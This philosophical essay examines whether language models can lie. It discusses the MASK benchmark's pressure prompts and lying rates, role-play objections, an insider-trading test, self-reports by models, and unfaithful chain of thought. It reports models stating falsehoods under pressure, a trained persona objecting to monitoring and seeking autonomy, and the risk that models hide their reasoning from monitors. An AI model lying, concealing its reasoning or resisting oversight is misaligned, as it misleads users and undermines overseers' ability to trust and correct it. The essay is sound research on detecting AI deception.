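Shevlin objects that roles normally need an actor. We can predict an angry character's behaviour because a real person intends to portray anger. If a language model has no mental states, a defender of the role-play view needs another explanation of why treating the model as a character predicts its behaviour. One explanation is that the model combines fragments of human writing. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealist game in which players each add to a drawing without seeing most of it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which switched between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a fairly stable character and use tools to look things up.

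The two lines about the weather also depend on different things. If we replaced the report of rain with one of sunshine, the assistant's answer would change, but Inspector Hobbs would still say it was dry, because the user asked for a dry scene. The assistant's answer also fits the later advice about the umbrella. So even if both are characters, only the assistant's line tracks the weather and guides what the system does about it. A character like that has much of what most theories require for belief, and calling it a role doesn't identify what it lacks.

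### What counts as a lie

Lying requires a gap between what someone says and what she believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure this gap in language models. They wrote $S$ for what the model states and $B$ for what it believes, and defined a lie as a statement with

$$S\neq B$$

made with the intent that someone believe $S$. The truth of $S$ is irrelevant. The liar in Leeds lies under this definition even though he happens to be right. A model that sincerely repeats a false statistic is inaccurate but honest.

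The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. In each example, one prompt pressures the model to say something false. In an invented case, a political campaign asks for a leaflet saying that poverty has almost disappeared. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief. Another language model works out which answer each response implies, and a program compares these answers.

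If the model puts poverty below 5 per cent in the leaflet but above 5 per cent in its neutral answers, it has lied. Avoiding an answer in the leaflet counts as evasion rather than lying. If the neutral answers are inconsistent with each other, the model has not lied either, because it has no belief to contradict.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask for disinformation, invented statistics, or the rest of a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others invite the model to deny a well-known fact or repeat an earlier lie. In the sixth kind, the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers do not ask neutral questions for this last kind, because they assume the model believes what the system prompt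 says.

Ren and colleagues published results for 30 models in March 2025. Among the ten with listed figures, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

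The main honesty score is 100 per cent minus the rate of lying, so a model that always evaded the question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 per cent, but no model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Claude must therefore have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief in at least 27 per cent of cases.

The researchers also built the intent to deceive into the situations instead of testing for it. This is reasonable when the model speaks to the person it might mislead, but the campaign that orders the false leaflet knows it is false. Only the voters would be deceived, and if the campaign prints the leaflet under its own name, we would normally call it the campaign's lie. The model may only have helped with that lie, as a speechwriter might.

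### Pretending or changing one's mind

Some of a model's apparent lies may be part of role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The system prompt suggests a way to conceal a security breach, and the President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It seems to have been writing a scene, and authors are not lying to their readers when they write a character who lies.

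Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to come up in ordinary use. The larger and newer models found most of them much less plausible than prompts from real software, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. (Asking the question may have made the models suspicious, as Smith and colleagues point out.)

Ren and colleagues tried to check that the models knew they were lying. They followed GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive answers, the model's reports of whether it had lied matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. But an actor offstage will also say that his lines were false. The agreement suggests that the model could still give the neutral answer when it stopped playing a part, but does not show that it had been trying to deceive anyone.

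A prompt can also change a model's belief, in which case the contradiction isn't a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. But after MASK prompts, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a neutral question in another conversation would show what Gemini usually believes, but not what this instance believed when it said it was Qwen.

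To test for an intent to deceive, we could change what the hearer knows. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it tries something else when its owner is sceptical, it is more likely to be responding to what she thinks. If a model offers the same false poverty figure to a reader who has the official one in front of her, it probably isn't choosing its words for their effect on her beliefs.

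### Words and actions

When a person tells her flatmate that the pavement is dry and then puts on her boots, we infer from the boots that she believes it is wet. Smith and colleagues object that in plain conversation a language model has nothing comparable. Its neutral answer and its answer under pressure are both text, so neither is an action we can use to judge the other. MASK treats the neutral answer as the belief. This is natural because the pressure can explain the other answer, but neutral questions may also put pressure on the model. It might give the respectable answer whenever it is asked directly and say something different in other settings.

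Tool use gives us more evidence of what a model believes, because we can compare its statements with its actions. If the agent organising the outdoor wedding told the couple that the village hall was available and then paid a deposit on another hall, we would suspect that it didn't believe what it had told them. In a test by Scheurer and colleagues, a model playing a trading bot gets a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information, so we can compare its reply with what it did.

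Even then, the action may be part of the role. The trading test gives the model an elaborate role, and the model may treat the trade as no more real than the boss. A tool call is also just text until other software acts on it. What an action tells us about belief also depends on what the agent wants, as it did with the woman's umbrella. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. For example, the wedding agent might have believed the hall was available and paid for the other one because it was cheaper.

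We can reduce this problem by choosing actions that need the same information whatever the agent wants. Suppose a coding agent tells the user that it has deleted a file and later opens that file at its old location. Whether it wants to help the user, finish quickly or cause trouble, it has to know that the file is there. If it did this repeatedly, across tasks with different goals, we would have good reason to trust the action over the statement. So tool use partly answers the objection, but we would still need to find out why the agent said it had deleted the file.

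### What a model reports about itself

A model might also tell us what it believes, wants or feels. Shevlin gives two reasons for caution about such reports. Models learn from text in which people constantly describe their inner lives, so we would expect them to produce such descriptions whether or not they had inner lives. They also say things about themselves that are plainly false. In 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a vending machine business in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

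Some self-reports are accurate. While training a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment, Jan Betley happened to ask it about its alignment, meaning whether its aims were good, and got the reply that it was misaligned. This was correct, since the training had made the model malicious on many other subjects. But it doesn't show that the model had examined its own state. Villains in stories often say that they are wicked, so if training had moved the model towards a villain's persona, that change could have produced both the bad behaviour and the self-report.

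Beckmann and Butlin tested more directly whether an internal state affects such reports. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had drifted towards the Aura persona. They then shifted the numbers the model had stored for its own earlier replies towards the assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully Aura).

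This was a small experiment on one model, but it shows that a model's description of itself can depend on its internal states as well as on the text in front of it. A report can have an internal cause without being *about* that cause, though. The edit changed which persona was active, and there is no reason to think it removed a ghost. Claims to be conscious are also easy to train. Chua and colleagues trained models on only 600 short questions and answers in which the model claimed consciousness, and the resulting persona also objected to monitoring and said it wanted autonomy. This might be a real desire that the training produced, or it might just be what such a character would be expected to say.

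Reports of belief are easier to get right. If you ask the woman in Leeds whether she believes that it is raining, she will probably look out of the window instead of examining her own mind. Similarly, a model can consult the weather report and output "I believe that it is raining." This statement about its belief may be correct even if the model has no special access to its inner states. To test for such access, researchers could raise the model's internal credence that it is raining, keep the weather report the same, and check whether the confidence it reports also rises. They would also have to check that the edit had not just made confident words more likely.

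### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A weather report doesn't show how a model reached its answer about the weather. The model's chain of thought seems to, but Smith and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that the written reasoning is not always faithful. For instance, a user might ask about two conflicting weather reports and add "I'm sure it's dry." The model might then reason about which weather station is more reliable and conclude that it is dry, although it would have concluded that it was raining without the user's remark. If the model never mentioned the remark, its reasoning would omit something that changed the answer. People also leave out such influences when they explain their conclusions, often without knowing it.

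Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. Smith and colleagues report that models' abilities drop considerably when they can't write out their thoughts, and that the most sophisticated known cases of deception by models still involve reasoning in words. In such cases the text helps to cause the answer. But a passage can cause an answer without recording any earlier thought. In Smolin and Wilder's branching test, for example, the model may have formed its credence by writing the passage.

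If we relied on a model's written reasoning to catch its lies, we would also miss any deception it did not write down. Smith and colleagues worry that more capable models may be able to plan without words or hide their reasoning in text that looks innocent.

For the weather in Leeds, the chain of thought might be one line, "The report shows rain." Researchers could delete the line and run the model again from that point. If it still output "It is raining", the answer did not depend on the line. They could then change the weather report to sunshine. If the answer changed, the line would have given the right reason for the original answer, even though writing it down had made no difference.
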